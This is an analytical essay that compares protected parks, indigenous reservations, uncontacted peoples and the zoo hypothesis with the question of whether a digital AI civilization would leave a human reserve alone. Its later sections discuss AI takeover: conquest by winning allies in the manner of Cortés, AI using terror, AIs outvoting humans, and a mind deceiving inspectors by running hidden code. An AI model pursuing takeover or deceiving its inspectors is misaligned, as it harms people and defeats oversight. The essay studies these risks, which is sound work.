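Many parks have lasted because nobody wanted the land for much else. When Senator John Conness asked Congress to protect Yosemite in 1864, he assured his colleagues that it was "for all public purposes worthless". In 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared protected land with other land in 147 countries. In most of them, the protected land was higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities, so it would have faced less pressure even without protection. Yosemite lost 30% of its area in 1905, once people wanted its timber and minerals. Golden Kroner and colleagues also cite evidence that tropical parks are more likely to lose protection if they are near population centres.

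The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska has oil under it, and for decades it depended on Congress for protection from drilling. Over 30 years, members made 114 unsuccessful proposals to allow drilling before Congress agreed in 2017. Supporters had to win only once, so even if each proposal had just a 1% chance of passing, the refuge would have had only a 31% chance of surviving 115 of them. After the law changed, the cost of working in such a remote place continued to protect the refuge. The first sale of drilling rights, in 2021, attracted no major oil company, and the second, in January 2025, attracted no bids.

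Rwanda charges most foreign tourists $1,500 for about an hour with its mountain gorillas and shares part of the income with nearby villages, which gives the government and the villagers a reason to protect the forest. People in a reserve might earn income from digital visitors in the same way, but that income would depend on the visitors staying interested.

Other animals survive because people like them. China has a national park of about 22,000 square kilometres for giant pandas, of which fewer than 2,000 live in the wild. This supports Paul Christiano's point that even slight concern for weaker creatures can be enough when sparing them takes few resources. But people like some species much more than others, and few beetle species have a park dedicated to them.

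### Who decides what a preserve is for

Yellowstone became the first national park in 1872, although a band of Shoshone called the Tukudika, or Sheep Eaters, lived in its mountains and several other peoples hunted there. By about 1880 the Tukudika had moved to reservations, including Fort Hall, partly because of government efforts to clear the park. The park's superintendent, Philetus Norris, wanted Native people kept out because he thought they would scare off tourists. He also spread the story that they had always avoided the area for fear of its geysers.

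In Tanzania, the British colonial government moved Maasai herders out of the Serengeti in 1959 to make a park for wildlife. It let them live in neighbouring Ngorongoro, and the governor promised that their interests would come before those of the animals. In 2022 Tanzania's government began moving the Maasai from Ngorongoro to a village about 600 kilometres away. The government says that the moves are voluntary and that the growing numbers of people and cattle are harming the wildlife. Human Rights Watch found in 2024 that officials had cut back schools and clinics to make people leave.

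Of the 269 reductions in protection that Golden Kroner and colleagues found in the United States, 186 came from a single 2016 rule that lets Native American tribes gather plants in national parks. They classed these changes as downgrades, but the rule gave the tribes back a small part of what they had lost to the parks.

Even animals in a park get only the protection that suits its managers. The managers of South Africa's Kruger National Park killed more than 14,000 elephants between 1967 and 1994 because they thought a larger herd would damage the vegetation. They were protecting a landscape and a species, and they treated individual elephants as expendable. The managers of a human preserve might similarly decide how many people should live there, or which customs were authentic enough to keep.

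Giving residents their own rights may make a preserve last longer as well as make it fairer. A case study summarised by Conservation International compared two protected areas, one that the government abolished and one that it reduced by about 10%, and concluded that secure Indigenous land rights help protection last. This fits the evidence that full legal title reduced deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon.

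### Peoples who refuse contact

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 peoples or groups in ten countries who avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them. Most know an outside world exists, and many are descended from people who fled it. Survival International is a campaigning organisation that wants governments to leave these peoples alone, so its figures need some care. It counts Brazil's 124 groups separately, following Brazilian practice, but treats related groups elsewhere as one people. Counting every group separately would give a higher total.

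The organisation says that extractive industries such as logging, mining and drilling threaten 96% of these groups, and that almost half could be wiped out within ten years if governments and companies do nothing. According to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), Daniel Aristizabal, who works for an international alliance that defends isolated peoples, said he lacked the information to endorse the ten-year claim but agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point.

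The evidence that contact kills is much stronger. Isolated peoples have no immunity to common diseases such as measles and flu. The Great Andamanese tribes of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, had almost 7,000 members before Britain colonised the islands in the 1850s. Disease and violence reduced them to 625 in the 1901 census and 19 in the 1961 census. About 50 are alive today. The starting figure is an estimate, but the population collapsed under any plausible figure.

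Good intentions have not prevented such deaths. For most of the twentieth century, Brazil's government sent teams to leave machetes and pans in the forest to attract isolated peoples. Sydney Possuelo, who led one of these expeditions, took doctors, medicines and a helicopter to meet the Arara in 1981 and was determined that nobody would die, but many of the Arara fell ill and died. In 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a policy of no contact. Its officials now look for traces such as trails and abandoned shelters, and the government can then close the area to outsiders while it decides on permanent boundaries. Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador later adopted similar policies.

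If digital minds were as persuasive as Moravec expected, they could harm humans without meaning to, though not by spreading diseases such as measles. A reserve might therefore need to limit messages as well as visitors.

### Two islands under one law

North Sentinel Island, also in the Andamans, belongs to India, though its inhabitants have probably never heard of India. Estimates of their number range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred. A regulation that India's president issued in 1956 lets the authorities bar outsiders from tribal reserves. The exclusion zone around the island extends five kilometres out to sea, according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe*. Officials tried for years to befriend the Sentinelese with gifts, but gave up in the 1990s. The official policy is now "eyes on, hands off", and some writers imagine aliens applying the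 same policy to Earth.

The Sentinelese enforce some of their protection themselves. They shot arrows at a helicopter that came to check on them after the 2004 tsunami, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. But arrows would not stop a navy. In April 2025 another American reached the island, hoping to meet them, and the Indian police arrested him after he left.

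The same regulation covers the Shompen, a few hundred people who live in the forests of Great Nicobar, some 500 kilometres to the south. Most of them refuse contact too. But Great Nicobar lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and India plans to build a huge port, an airport and a city there. According to Survival International, the plan would bring 650,000 settlers to the island. The government says it won't displace the Shompen. Even so, contact would be very hard to avoid with so many newcomers. Officials had warned against large projects of this kind in their 2015 policy on the Shompen.

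Both peoples live under the same government and law. The main difference is that India has found a use for Great Nicobar, while North Sentinel is small, surrounded by reefs and of little economic value.

### When the guardians change their minds

Recognising a people's right to be left alone is easier than enforcing it, which requires boats, fuel and staff every year. Colombia recognises the right in law but has no working agency to monitor isolated peoples, and 16 of its 18 known groups have no official recognition or protected land. In late 2024 it created its first territory for isolated peoples, to protect the Yuri and Passé. Two years earlier, observers had counted almost 300 illegal mining dredges on the river that runs through it.

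Isolated peoples also have no way to reward a politician who spends money on them. Critics quoted in PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* say governments neglect these groups because they don't vote and because others want their land.

An election can therefore change isolated peoples' situation without their knowing it happened. In 2019 Jair Bolsonaro's government dismissed Bruno Pereira, the head of Brazil's unit for isolated peoples, soon after he had organised a large raid on illegal miners. It later gave the job to a former missionary. Pereira joined an Indigenous organisation in the Javari Valley, where poachers murdered him and the journalist Dom Phillips in 2022. Lula's government has been friendlier, but Lula supports oil drilling near the mouth of the Amazon, which Survival International says would put at least two isolated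 groups at severe risk.

Voters sometimes choose restraint. Ecuadorians voted in a 2023 referendum to close an oil field in Yasuní National Park, where three isolated peoples live. Companies still pump oil from other parts of the area.

Officials and judges can also disagree for decades about whether a people should have a territory. Local people in western Brazil had been reporting signs of the Kawahiva since at least the 1980s. In 1999 the government confirmed that the group existed, and in 2001 it gave their land temporary protection. A judge lifted the protection in 2005 after lobbying by loggers and local politicians, and it was restored only after a campaign. The Kawahiva's territory still had no permanent boundaries when Survival International published its report in 2025, and loggers had been invading it throughout.

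People who want to protect isolated groups disagree about how to do it. In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in the journal *Science* that leaving these groups alone would fail, because miners and loggers would reach them anyway, and that planned contact, with doctors who stayed for a long time, would save more lives. Survival International rejects this and points to cases like the Arara's. Medicine may have improved since then. A group that came out of the forest in 2014 recovered from flu after Brazilian doctors treated them. But one badly run expedition could still destroy a small people.

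Neither supporters nor opponents of contacting isolated peoples can ask them what they want without making contact. In 2020, isolated people in western Brazil killed Rieli Franciscato, an official who had spent much of his career keeping intruders off Indigenous land. They probably mistook him for an intruder.

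## The zoo hypothesis: would advanced civilizations leave weaker ones alone?

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life could be almost everywhere and that other civilizations might have set Earth aside as "part of a wilderness area or zoo". Humanity would then be in a similar position to the people of North Sentinel Island, who have probably never heard of the country that protects them.

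Nobody has found any sign of these civilizations. But debating Ball's idea has made astronomers think carefully about when powerful neighbours would leave a weaker one alone for millions or billions of years.

### Why the silence is puzzling

Ball was answering the question "Where is everybody?", which the physicist Enrico Fermi asked at Los Alamos in 1950. The Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, according to Crawford (2026), *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*. If technology usually takes as long to appear as it did on Earth, the typical civilization should have a head start of about 2.5 billion years on ours. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need only about ten million years to cross the Galaxy, according to Ivliev (2026), *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*.

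A lack of radio signals is fairly easy to explain. The number of civilizations that exist at any one time is

$$N = R \times L$$

where *R* is the number that arise each year and *L* is how many years they last on average. Crawford considers an optimistic case in which one arises every year and lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist today, and the nearest would probably be thousands of light-years away, perhaps too far for present searches to detect. But about ten billion would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, or one for every ten stars. It is much harder to explain why none of them ever took over Earth, where life has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference.

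### Zoos, bans and planetariums

Ball assumed that most civilizations would be far behind or far ahead of humanity, because humans have had advanced technology for such a short time. Felton (2022), in *The Laboratory Hypothesis*, quotes his expectation that those behind would usually be "engulfed and destroyed, tamed, or perhaps assimilated", as had happened on Earth. The most advanced would then control everything, so only their attitude to Earth would matter. The animals in a perfect zoo don't know about the keepers, so Ball concluded that astronomers could refute his hypothesis by finding aliens but could never confirm it. He also mentioned a version he called "morbid and grotesque", in which Earth is a laboratory and people are the experiment.

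In his "interdict hypothesis" of 1987, Martyn Fogg supposed that civilizations had filled the Galaxy long ago and had come to value knowledge above other resources, so they agreed to ban interference with planets that had native life. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, describes the ban as protecting both sides.

In *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (2001), the novelist Stephen Baxter proposed that humans live inside a simulation that makes the universe look empty. He estimated that a civilization with the energy of a whole galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing present-day humanity, but that no conceivable machine could do the same for a human culture spread across about 100 light-years. People could therefore test the idea by settling other stars.

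None of this explains how independent civilizations would come to share a policy. *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (Hair, 2011) suggests that they might follow the first one. Hair simulated when civilizations would appear and found that the first could have been alone in the Galaxy for up to 300 million years in some runs. With that much of a lead, it could be there when each new civilization emerged and teach it the rules.

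### Reasons to hold back

Fogg's proposed reason for leaving weaker civilizations alone is scientific interest. Disturbing a planet that has developed alone for billions of years destroys information that may exist nowhere else. However, a curious civilization would probably learn less from the hundredth undisturbed planet than from the first, so it might preserve a few and use the rest. It might also decide that a good enough record of a planet could replace the planet itself. Vladimir Nesov suggests that superintelligences could scan everyone's brain and then take the planet, which would satisfy many civilizations motivated by curiosity.

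An advanced civilization might also leave a weaker one alone out of concern for it. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, cites an argument by Kuiper and Morris that full access to a superior civilization's knowledge would end humanity's own development. Ball agreed that he would rather do research than be a "perpetual pupil". The astronomer David Brin imagined something closer to a nursery, whose keepers wait for a young species to mature.

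Ball was less worried that contact would destroy human culture. He borrowed the ecological principle that species can destroy one another when they compete directly for the same resources, and doubted that a civilization millions of years ahead would be competing with humans for anything. But groups can compete for the same land even when they want it for entirely different purposes, as the Sioux and the gold miners did in the Black Hills.

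The advanced civilization might also have no use for Earth. In 1985, Ball listed ten possible answers to Fermi's question, one of which is that aliens know about humans and ignore them: "We pose no threat, and we have nothing they want." He thought this answer was likely, but unpopular because people like to feel important. Earth would add almost nothing to a civilization that owned the Galaxy, but as Yudkowsky argued about sunlight, that alone is no reason to spare it. A civilization that was only ignoring Earth would have no reason to keep others away.

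### One defector is enough

In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, Forgan (2011) points out that a zoo could work if only one civilization is close enough to reach Earth, or if all the civilizations that can reach it obey a ban on contact. Under a ban, a single civilization can end the zoo with one message or spacecraft.

The ban would also have to last. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) quotes Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who argue that civilizations with separate origins would all have to agree on the same rules and perhaps keep them for billions of years. Critics call this assumption the "monocultural fallacy". Stars also drift past one another, so the stars near Earth keep changing, and any civilization that arrived with them would have to respect a decision others had made.

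Suppose 100 civilizations can reach Earth and each has the same small, independent chance of breaking the ban in any year. For the ban to have a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, that yearly chance could be no higher than about one in 140 billion. Real civilizations would influence one another, which might help the ban last. But each would probably contain many factions, and Ivliev's figures suggest that a single faction could supply the energy for the trip. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about as much energy as the sunlight that crosses one square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours.

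Anyone who enforces the ban by attacking trespassers should expect retaliation, according to an objection discussed in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024), and trespassers who control many star systems could retaliate on a large scale. Forethought's plan to put a nightwatchman on every probe avoids this problem only if one civilization launches all the probes.

Still, the single-defector objection is much stronger against secrecy than against preservation. A friendly radio message from a dissenting civilization would end the secrecy but leave Earth and its inhabitants in place. To end the preservation as well, the defector would have to reach Earth, do serious damage and get past anyone who objected. Residents of a human reserve would already know about their neighbours, so they would need protection only from defectors who would do such damage.

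Amri Wandel has tried to defend the hypothesis by shortening the time aliens would have needed to hide. If they care only about societies with technology, that might be just a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. This makes the secrecy more believable but doesn't explain the preservation, because somebody would still have had to spare Earth during the billions of years when it had nothing they cared about.

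### Whether a "galactic club" could form

Duncan Forgan, an astrophysicist, tested Hair's idea by taking account of distance. An early civilization can shape a later one from the start only if its signals arrive before the later one develops the technology to receive them. This requires

$$c\,\Delta t > d$$

where *c* is the speed of light, Δ*t* is the time between the emergence of the two civilizations and *d* is the distance between them.

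In his 2011 study, Forgan simulated between 100 and 10,000 civilizations placed at random in a ring roughly 23,000 to 29,000 light-years from the Galaxy's centre, with dates of emergence that followed a bell curve. He ran each version 10,000 times and checked whether each civilization could influence the next one to emerge. The chain of influence broke repeatedly, and it also broke at least once in all 30 runs of a more realistic simulation in which civilizations were rare.

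These breaks may matter less than Forgan suggests. Light could cross the whole ring in under 60,000 years, so an isolated civilization would hear from older ones fairly soon by galactic standards, though it might have formed firm ideas of its own by then. The study also seems to contain an error that makes light far too slow. It converts one result into a head start of about 50 million years, but the units it uses should give about 150,000 years. If the same error affected the simulations, the chain broke too often in them.

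Forgan's 2016 model also lets civilizations die out. He placed them in a wider ring, about 20,000 to 33,000 light-years from the galactic centre, and gave each a lifetime. A new civilization joined an existing group if the group's founder could signal to it before it emerged and while both still existed. Otherwise it founded its own group. Forgan ran each combination of settings 30 times and counted the groups. A single group would be a "galactic club" able to agree on a policy towards Earth, while several would be "cliques" that might disagree.

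When civilizations lasted 100,000 years on average, the result depended heavily on when they emerged. If their dates of emergence had a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilization was isolated until there were more than about 300. With a standard deviation of one million years and over a thousand civilizations, the number of groups fell to about three. Forgan then fixed the number of civilizations at 500 and varied their lifetimes. In his detailed results, the minimum average lifetime for a single group to form is around 250,000 years, but in his abstract it is several million. One very long-lived early civilization was not enough to unite the others.

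Hair's argument works best if the first civilization has a long head start, but in Forgan's model a long gap makes the first more likely to die out before the second appears. A club therefore needs many civilizations to emerge at nearly the same time. Forgan thinks this is unlikely because no known process could synchronise evolution across the whole Galaxy. Even gamma-ray bursts, which might sterilise many planets at once, would affect only part of it.

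The model covers only how groups start. Forgan accepts that groups could later meet and negotiate a common policy, or that a group could abandon its own policy. He concludes that if the whole Galaxy follows one rule about Earth, some groups probably imposed it on others through politics or war. Earth's safety would then depend on what the winners wanted, much as the safety of Kruger's elephants depended on what the park's managers wanted.

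### Visitors before there were people

The astronomer Ben Zuckerman thinks that any aliens who came to Earth would have arrived long before there were humans to hide from. In *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019), he argues that any advanced civilization would build space telescopes able to detect life on planets hundreds of light-years away. Oxygen has made Earth recognisable as a living planet for about 2 billion years, and in that time millions of Sun-like stars have passed within a few hundred light-years. A civilization around one of them would have had about a million years to decide whether to send a ship, and even a 1,000-year voyage would have been much shorter than the wait for humans to evolve and build radios.

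The aliens would probably have stayed after coming so far, as the Polynesians who reached Hawaii did. They would have had no reason to hide from dinosaurs or fish. Zuckerman says that by the time humans appeared, the aliens would have been all over the Solar System and in plain sight.

This is a good argument against a secret zoo. It is weaker against a wilderness area, since visitors who cared about life in general might have kept off Earth from the beginning and lived on asteroids. But astronomers should then be able to find traces of them in the Solar System, and so far none have been found. Zuckerman also assumes that civilizations are curious. A few might not be, but he needs only one curious civilization among millions of passing stars.

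### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

In a *Nature Astronomy* paper published online in December 2023 and in print in 2024, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch asked whether the choice is now "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that other technological civilizations have always been very rare or have never existed. They doubt that a crowded Galaxy could hide its waste heat, its space debris and all its inhabited planets, but they take the zoo hypothesis seriously because they find the other explanations for a crowded but silent Galaxy even less convincing.

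By 2026 Crawford had grown more doubtful of the zoo hypothesis. If civilizations were common, he argues, there would be no reason to expect all of them to obey the zoo's rules, so the hypothesis would not explain why we see none of them. He therefore thinks civilizations are probably rare, because at least one step between lifeless chemistry and technology is very unlikely. A zoo might still be possible with only a few civilizations, especially if one dominated the rest.

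Ivliev reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that once artificial intelligence can run mines and factories in space without people, sending out probes becomes so cheap and useful that some civilizations would surely do it, if only to study other planets and keep backup copies of their own knowledge and biology. He expects them to do this quietly, with small probes and limited copying. Since nobody has found any such probes, he infers that no old, stable civilization with this technology arose close enough to reach the Solar System. In another 2026 paper, Sergey Popov argues that AI advisers might talk civilizations out of large-scale expansion by treating prestige and romance as bad reasons for it. Ivliev replies that expansion can also reduce risk.

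Crawford proposes a test of the zoo hypothesis that might work even if advanced civilizations were hiding carefully. Any civilization that mined asteroids would create clouds of debris, and the light of its star would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some would eventually settle on the Moon. Scientists could search lunar soil for micron-sized grains of unusual alloys, which would give some indication of how many spacefaring civilizations had ever existed, even if none had visited. Finding many planets with complex life but no technology would be more ambiguous, because it might mean either that civilizations were hiding or that complex life seldom develops technology.

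In *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015), João Pedro de Magalhães suggested a cheaper test, using television and radio to invite any watching aliens to reply. He thought a reply was unlikely. Silence would prove little, because aliens determined to stay hidden would ignore the invitation.

### Conditions for being left alone

Judging by this debate, a stronger civilization would preserve a weaker one only under fairly demanding conditions. It would need plenty of resources elsewhere and some reason to prefer leaving the weaker one undisturbed. Everyone able to reach the place would have to share that preference, or a dominant power would have to enforce it on those who did not. New arrivals would have to accept the rule, and later generations would have to keep it even after the original reasons no longer persuaded them.

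A digital civilization could agree on a rule about Earth more easily than Forgan's scattered species, because it would begin in a single place. Light travels from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours, so its members could settle the rule before any of them left for other stars. They would be in the position Hair imagined for the first civilization, and their colonies would already know the rule when they set out. But factions could still form later, and one that wanted Earth would have a much shorter journey than any alien.

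Silence in the sky doesn't show that advanced civilizations leave weaker ones alone, because astronomers would see the same empty sky if every civilization were hiding or if none existed. Earth's survival isn't reassuring evidence either. If aliens took over 99 of every 100 planets with life before intelligent natives could evolve, the natives of the hundredth would still find that nobody had ever disturbed them.

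## Where the comparison with history breaks down

In the historical cases, the stronger neighbours were also humans, who needed land, water and food for the same reasons as the people they surrounded. A digital civilization would have different needs and abilities. Some of these differences would make a human reserve easier to keep than an indigenous reservation, and others harder.

### Different needs

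Unlike Georgia's cotton planters, digital minds could move to the Moon. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, which compares AI with extraterrestrials, notes that digital beings would reshape a planet by building power grids and data centres, not by making it comfortable for living bodies. They would have no use for soil or rain, which were much of what made Indigenous land worth taking. These differences are probably the best reason to expect a human reserve to do better than the Great Sioux Reservation did, at least once industry in space is cheap.

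Digital minds may not need human labour either, in which case they would lack the motive of South African employers, who profited from keeping workers' families in the homelands. But needing people can also restrain a conqueror. In the discussion of Daniel Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a reader pointed out that the Spanish at first left most local power structures in Mexico intact, because they didn't speak the languages and relied on local elites to collect tribute and supply forced labour. If nobody needs people's work, they can't use strikes as leverage, and their neighbours have less reason to keep their institutions running.

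### Shaping the neighbour

Unlike the Cherokee, who had no say in what Georgians would want, humans can influence what digital minds will want because they build and train them. They can also read and edit the numbers that make up an AI's neural network, which they probably couldn't do with an alien's brain. So far this access is of limited use, because researchers can interpret only a little of what those numbers do.

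Humans will also write the first laws that digital minds live under, and they may be able to design the minds that later decide whether to keep those laws. India's princes and Zimbabwe's white settlers also bargained while they still held power, but they had no such control over the voters who would later decide whether to keep the bargain.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that small clauses in early space law could matter enormously later. For example, a treaty could make any claim to resources outside the Solar System depend on international agreement, or set limits that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Advocates might meet little resistance now, because governments regard rapid expansion into space as very unlikely. A clause protecting Earth's sunlight might be just as easy to pass. But governments may regret such promises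 once they want the resources they agreed to leave alone. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux six years before Custer's expedition reported gold there.

How much shaping helps also depends on who does it. Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, writes in *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista et al., 2018) that he fears superintelligences that work for governments and corporations and act on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples, rather than rogue ones. He would like Indigenous developers to build AI on other values, but he accepts that they would produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. His worry applies to a human reserve too, because a company could make its AI completely obedient and then tell it to acquire the reserve.

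### Promises that machines can check

The Sioux could not have known that President Grant had secretly told the army to stop turning miners back. Two programs that could read each other's code might not have this problem. Each could commit to keeping an agreement, provided the other's code showed the same commitment. Game theorists call a stable outcome of this kind a program equilibrium. Several digital powers might use such commitments to bind one another to leave Earth alone.

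Inspecting code for assurance would work less well between digital minds and humans than among digital minds. Nobody can read a human brain this way, so humans could not offer the same assurance in return. Humans would also have to trust machines to check the code for them. A digital mind could show inspectors one program while running another, so they would also need access to its hardware.

People may come to regret a promise that nobody can break, so Forethought proposes that major new laws should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade governments outside the United States to join. A human reserve might also be easier to set up on temporary terms. But if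 digital minds kept growing stronger, its residents would have less to bargain with at each renewal.

### Nobody to appeal to

Some territories in the past had help from an outside power. Britain kept South Africa out of Bechuanaland, and Austria pressed Italy over South Tyrol for decades. If digital minds controlled most of the world's industry and weapons, any power strong enough to restrain them would also be digital. A reserve for biological humans would then have no outside protector unless the digital civilization was split into rival powers.

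Relying on those rivals would be risky, because people who asked one digital power to protect them from another might end up helping it conquer them. Kokotajlo described conquest as partly a diplomatic process, in which an invader wins allies by looking like the best bet and then uses them in the next battle. By his account, local allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army. His talk was a response to people who assumed that an AI would need more strength than the rest of the world combined to take over.

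Cortés's allies fared better than his enemies. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* notes that the Spanish gave them substantial long-term benefits, and suggests that AIs might keep promises to humans to earn a reputation for honesty. A reputation for punishing opponents terribly could be just as useful to AIs. The essay also explains why rivalry might lead to an earlier attack. Cortés took a huge gamble partly to conquer the Aztecs before another European did.

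### A gap that may not close

Kokotajlo stresses that the conquistadors' advantages were modest. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the men gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Smallpox helped the Spanish in the Americas, but Afonso de Albuquerque had no comparable help when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in planning and foresight than Cortés had, so it might need even fewer resources at the start.

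Weaker peoples in history could catch up with stronger ones. The Basotho acquired guns and fought the Cape Colony to a stalemate, and Indigenous lawyers learned to win cases in the courts of the states that had taken their land. Biological humans could copy digital minds' tools and laws but not the speed of their thinking. Anyone who came to think that fast would probably have become the kind of being the reserve was meant to exclude.

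A larger gap might at least make a takeover less cruel. The essay on Cortés argues that he used terror because he was not sure of winning. An AI in his position might torture people to make others submit, but one that could win easily would not need to.

### Equals and fellow voters

Many historical minorities regained rights partly because the majority came to see them as equals and because politicians needed their votes. If there were a trillion digital minds with one vote each, eight billion humans would cast 0.8% of the votes, about the same share as Indigenous people in Brazil. Digital minds could then decide who owned what, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, unless humans had restricted their votes or designed most of them to favour the reserve.

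Humans could find it even harder to win recognition as equals. Digital minds might be fond of humans but think of them roughly as people think of pandas. However, Lewis and colleagues describe traditions in which respect does not depend on equality. They quote the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., for whom respect includes self-discipline towards other forms of life and an effort to make agreements with them. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, told Pechawis that he would accept an AI as a relative, but added that most people would treat a baby giraffe differently from a baby grandchild. Digital minds might similarly accept humans in a reserve as relatives but treat them differently from closer kin.

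### A loss that nobody could repair

The Sioux and the Anishinaabe could wait more than a century for a judgment because their descendants survived. The residents of a human reserve might leave no descendants, so the court rulings that revived old treaty promises are much less reassuring than they seem.

States can also learn from their failures, as Congress did when it saw some of the results of termination and restored several tribes. But a neighbour that destroyed the only human reserve would have nothing left to restore. The time before the first serious breach therefore matters much more for humans than it did for most historical communities.

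### Fifty years at a thousand times the speed

China promised that Hong Kong could keep its way of life for fifty years. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one, fifty years would seem like fifty thousand, about ten times as long as people have had writing. If humans asked for a month to consider a new treaty, the wait would seem to such a mind like more than eighty years.

Speed of thought matters most if promises fail because people reconsider them. Suppose a guarantee has a 0.5% chance of ending in any calendar year, which gives it an even chance of lasting 138 years. If that 0.5% applies instead to each year as experienced by a mind a thousand times faster, the guarantee has an even chance of lasting about 50 calendar days.

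The true figure would probably lie somewhere in between. Mines and factories take time to build however fast their owners think, and many historical breaches followed physical events such as a gold strike. Exact copying could also keep a mind's opinions stable for far longer than any human dynasty could. But no human institution has kept a promise for fifty thousand years, so we cannot tell from history whether anyone could.

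How a treaty measures time could matter. Forethought suggests that some laws could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. Suppose a law were set to expire after fifty years' worth of computation, measured at the world's rate when the law was signed. If computing doubled every year, the law would expire in its sixth year, so humans should insist on calendar years in any treaty.

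### How long abundance would last

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a civilization that used as much energy as the sunlight striking Earth could still grow about two billion times larger. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{1}{4.5 \times 10^{-10}}\right) \approx 31$$

Energy use would take about 730 years to double 31 times if it grew 3% a year, or 31 years if it doubled every year. Humanity's present energy use is about 13 doublings below the starting point, which adds roughly 300 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

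At the end of that time, taking Earth's share of the light would allow only about half a second more growth at 3% a year. A civilization that planned ahead would have to stop growing or expand to other stars anyway, so it might as well leave Earth alone. But if nobody could stop, for instance because rivals were each taking whatever they could reach, abundance would only have delayed the pressure on Earth.

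Abundance could also create the greatest danger to a reserve, a single dominant neighbour. Forethought warns that a country or company that took the Solar System's unclaimed resources first could outgrow all its rivals without a war, and therefore suggests delaying large-scale use of space. A delay might preserve a balance of power, but it would also keep more of the growing industry on Earth, next to the humans it was supposed to leave undisturbed.

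### Leaving seven eighths as wilderness

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan argue that as long as growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the exploitable material in planets, moons, asteroids and comets.

They chose one eighth because three more doublings would use up everything. If the space economy grew by 3.5% a year, roughly the rate at which iron production has grown since the early Industrial Revolution, it would double every 20 years and reach the limit in about 400. People would then have only 60 years to stop that growth before the material ran out. Using the icy bodies of the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, would add only about 60 years, and the much more distant comets of the Oort cloud about 80.

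The table gives the warning time at several growth rates, along with the time needed to go from Earth's sunlight to the Sun's whole output.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) | From one eighth to everything (years) | From Earth's sunlight to the whole Sun (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 105 | 1,090 |
| 3% | 23.5 | 70 | 730 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 60 | 630 |
| 5% | 14 | 43 | 440 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 22 | 230 |
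| 100% | 1 | 3 | 31 |

It would be a long time before the limit felt strict. Elvis and Milligan estimate that one eighth of the iron in the main asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. They want people to adopt the rule early because it will be much harder to agree on once companies and governments have something to lose. A human reserve would also be much harder to agree on at that point, and the experience of the Sioux suggests that Elvis and Milligan are right to want an early agreement.

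But the rule would not protect Earth by itself. It covers solid bodies and planets' atmospheres, not sunlight, so a civilization could obey it and still block Earth's sunlight. It also allows heavier use of one place to be balanced by lighter use of another, so somebody could propose using Earth heavily. Elvis and Milligan take their idea of wilderness from a 1964 American law that defines it as somewhere people visit but do not stay, which is nearly the opposite of what a human reserve would need.

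They also base the three-doubling margin partly on how badly people judge exponential growth. Digital minds would presumably judge it correctly, but that wouldn't make rivals stop in time. If use doubled yearly, even a perfect forecast made at the limit would leave only three years to negotiate.

### Whether the choice of precedent decides the answer

The choice of precedent can determine, without further argument, whether someone expects a human reserve to last. People who compare digital minds to the British in Tasmania will expect the reserve to fall, while those who compare them to the Finns in Åland will expect it to last.

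Some evidence suggests that comparisons influence people this way. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. The metaphor's effect was limited, since policing was still the more popular answer in both groups.

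The review concludes that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is too forgiving when people use analogies to make predictions, since predictions can fail, but it is good advice for choosing which analogy to use. The Black Hills are a suitable case for studying what officials do when protected land becomes valuable, but a poor one for guessing what a neighbour that doesn't need food would find valuable. *Analysis of key AI analogies* warns that no precedent matches AI on all of the fifty or more features that matter for governing it, so relying on a single precedent means overlooking some of them.

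Loose comparisons can still be useful for suggesting possibilities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits the comparison between AI and nuclear technology with making ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, though critics often say the two are too different.

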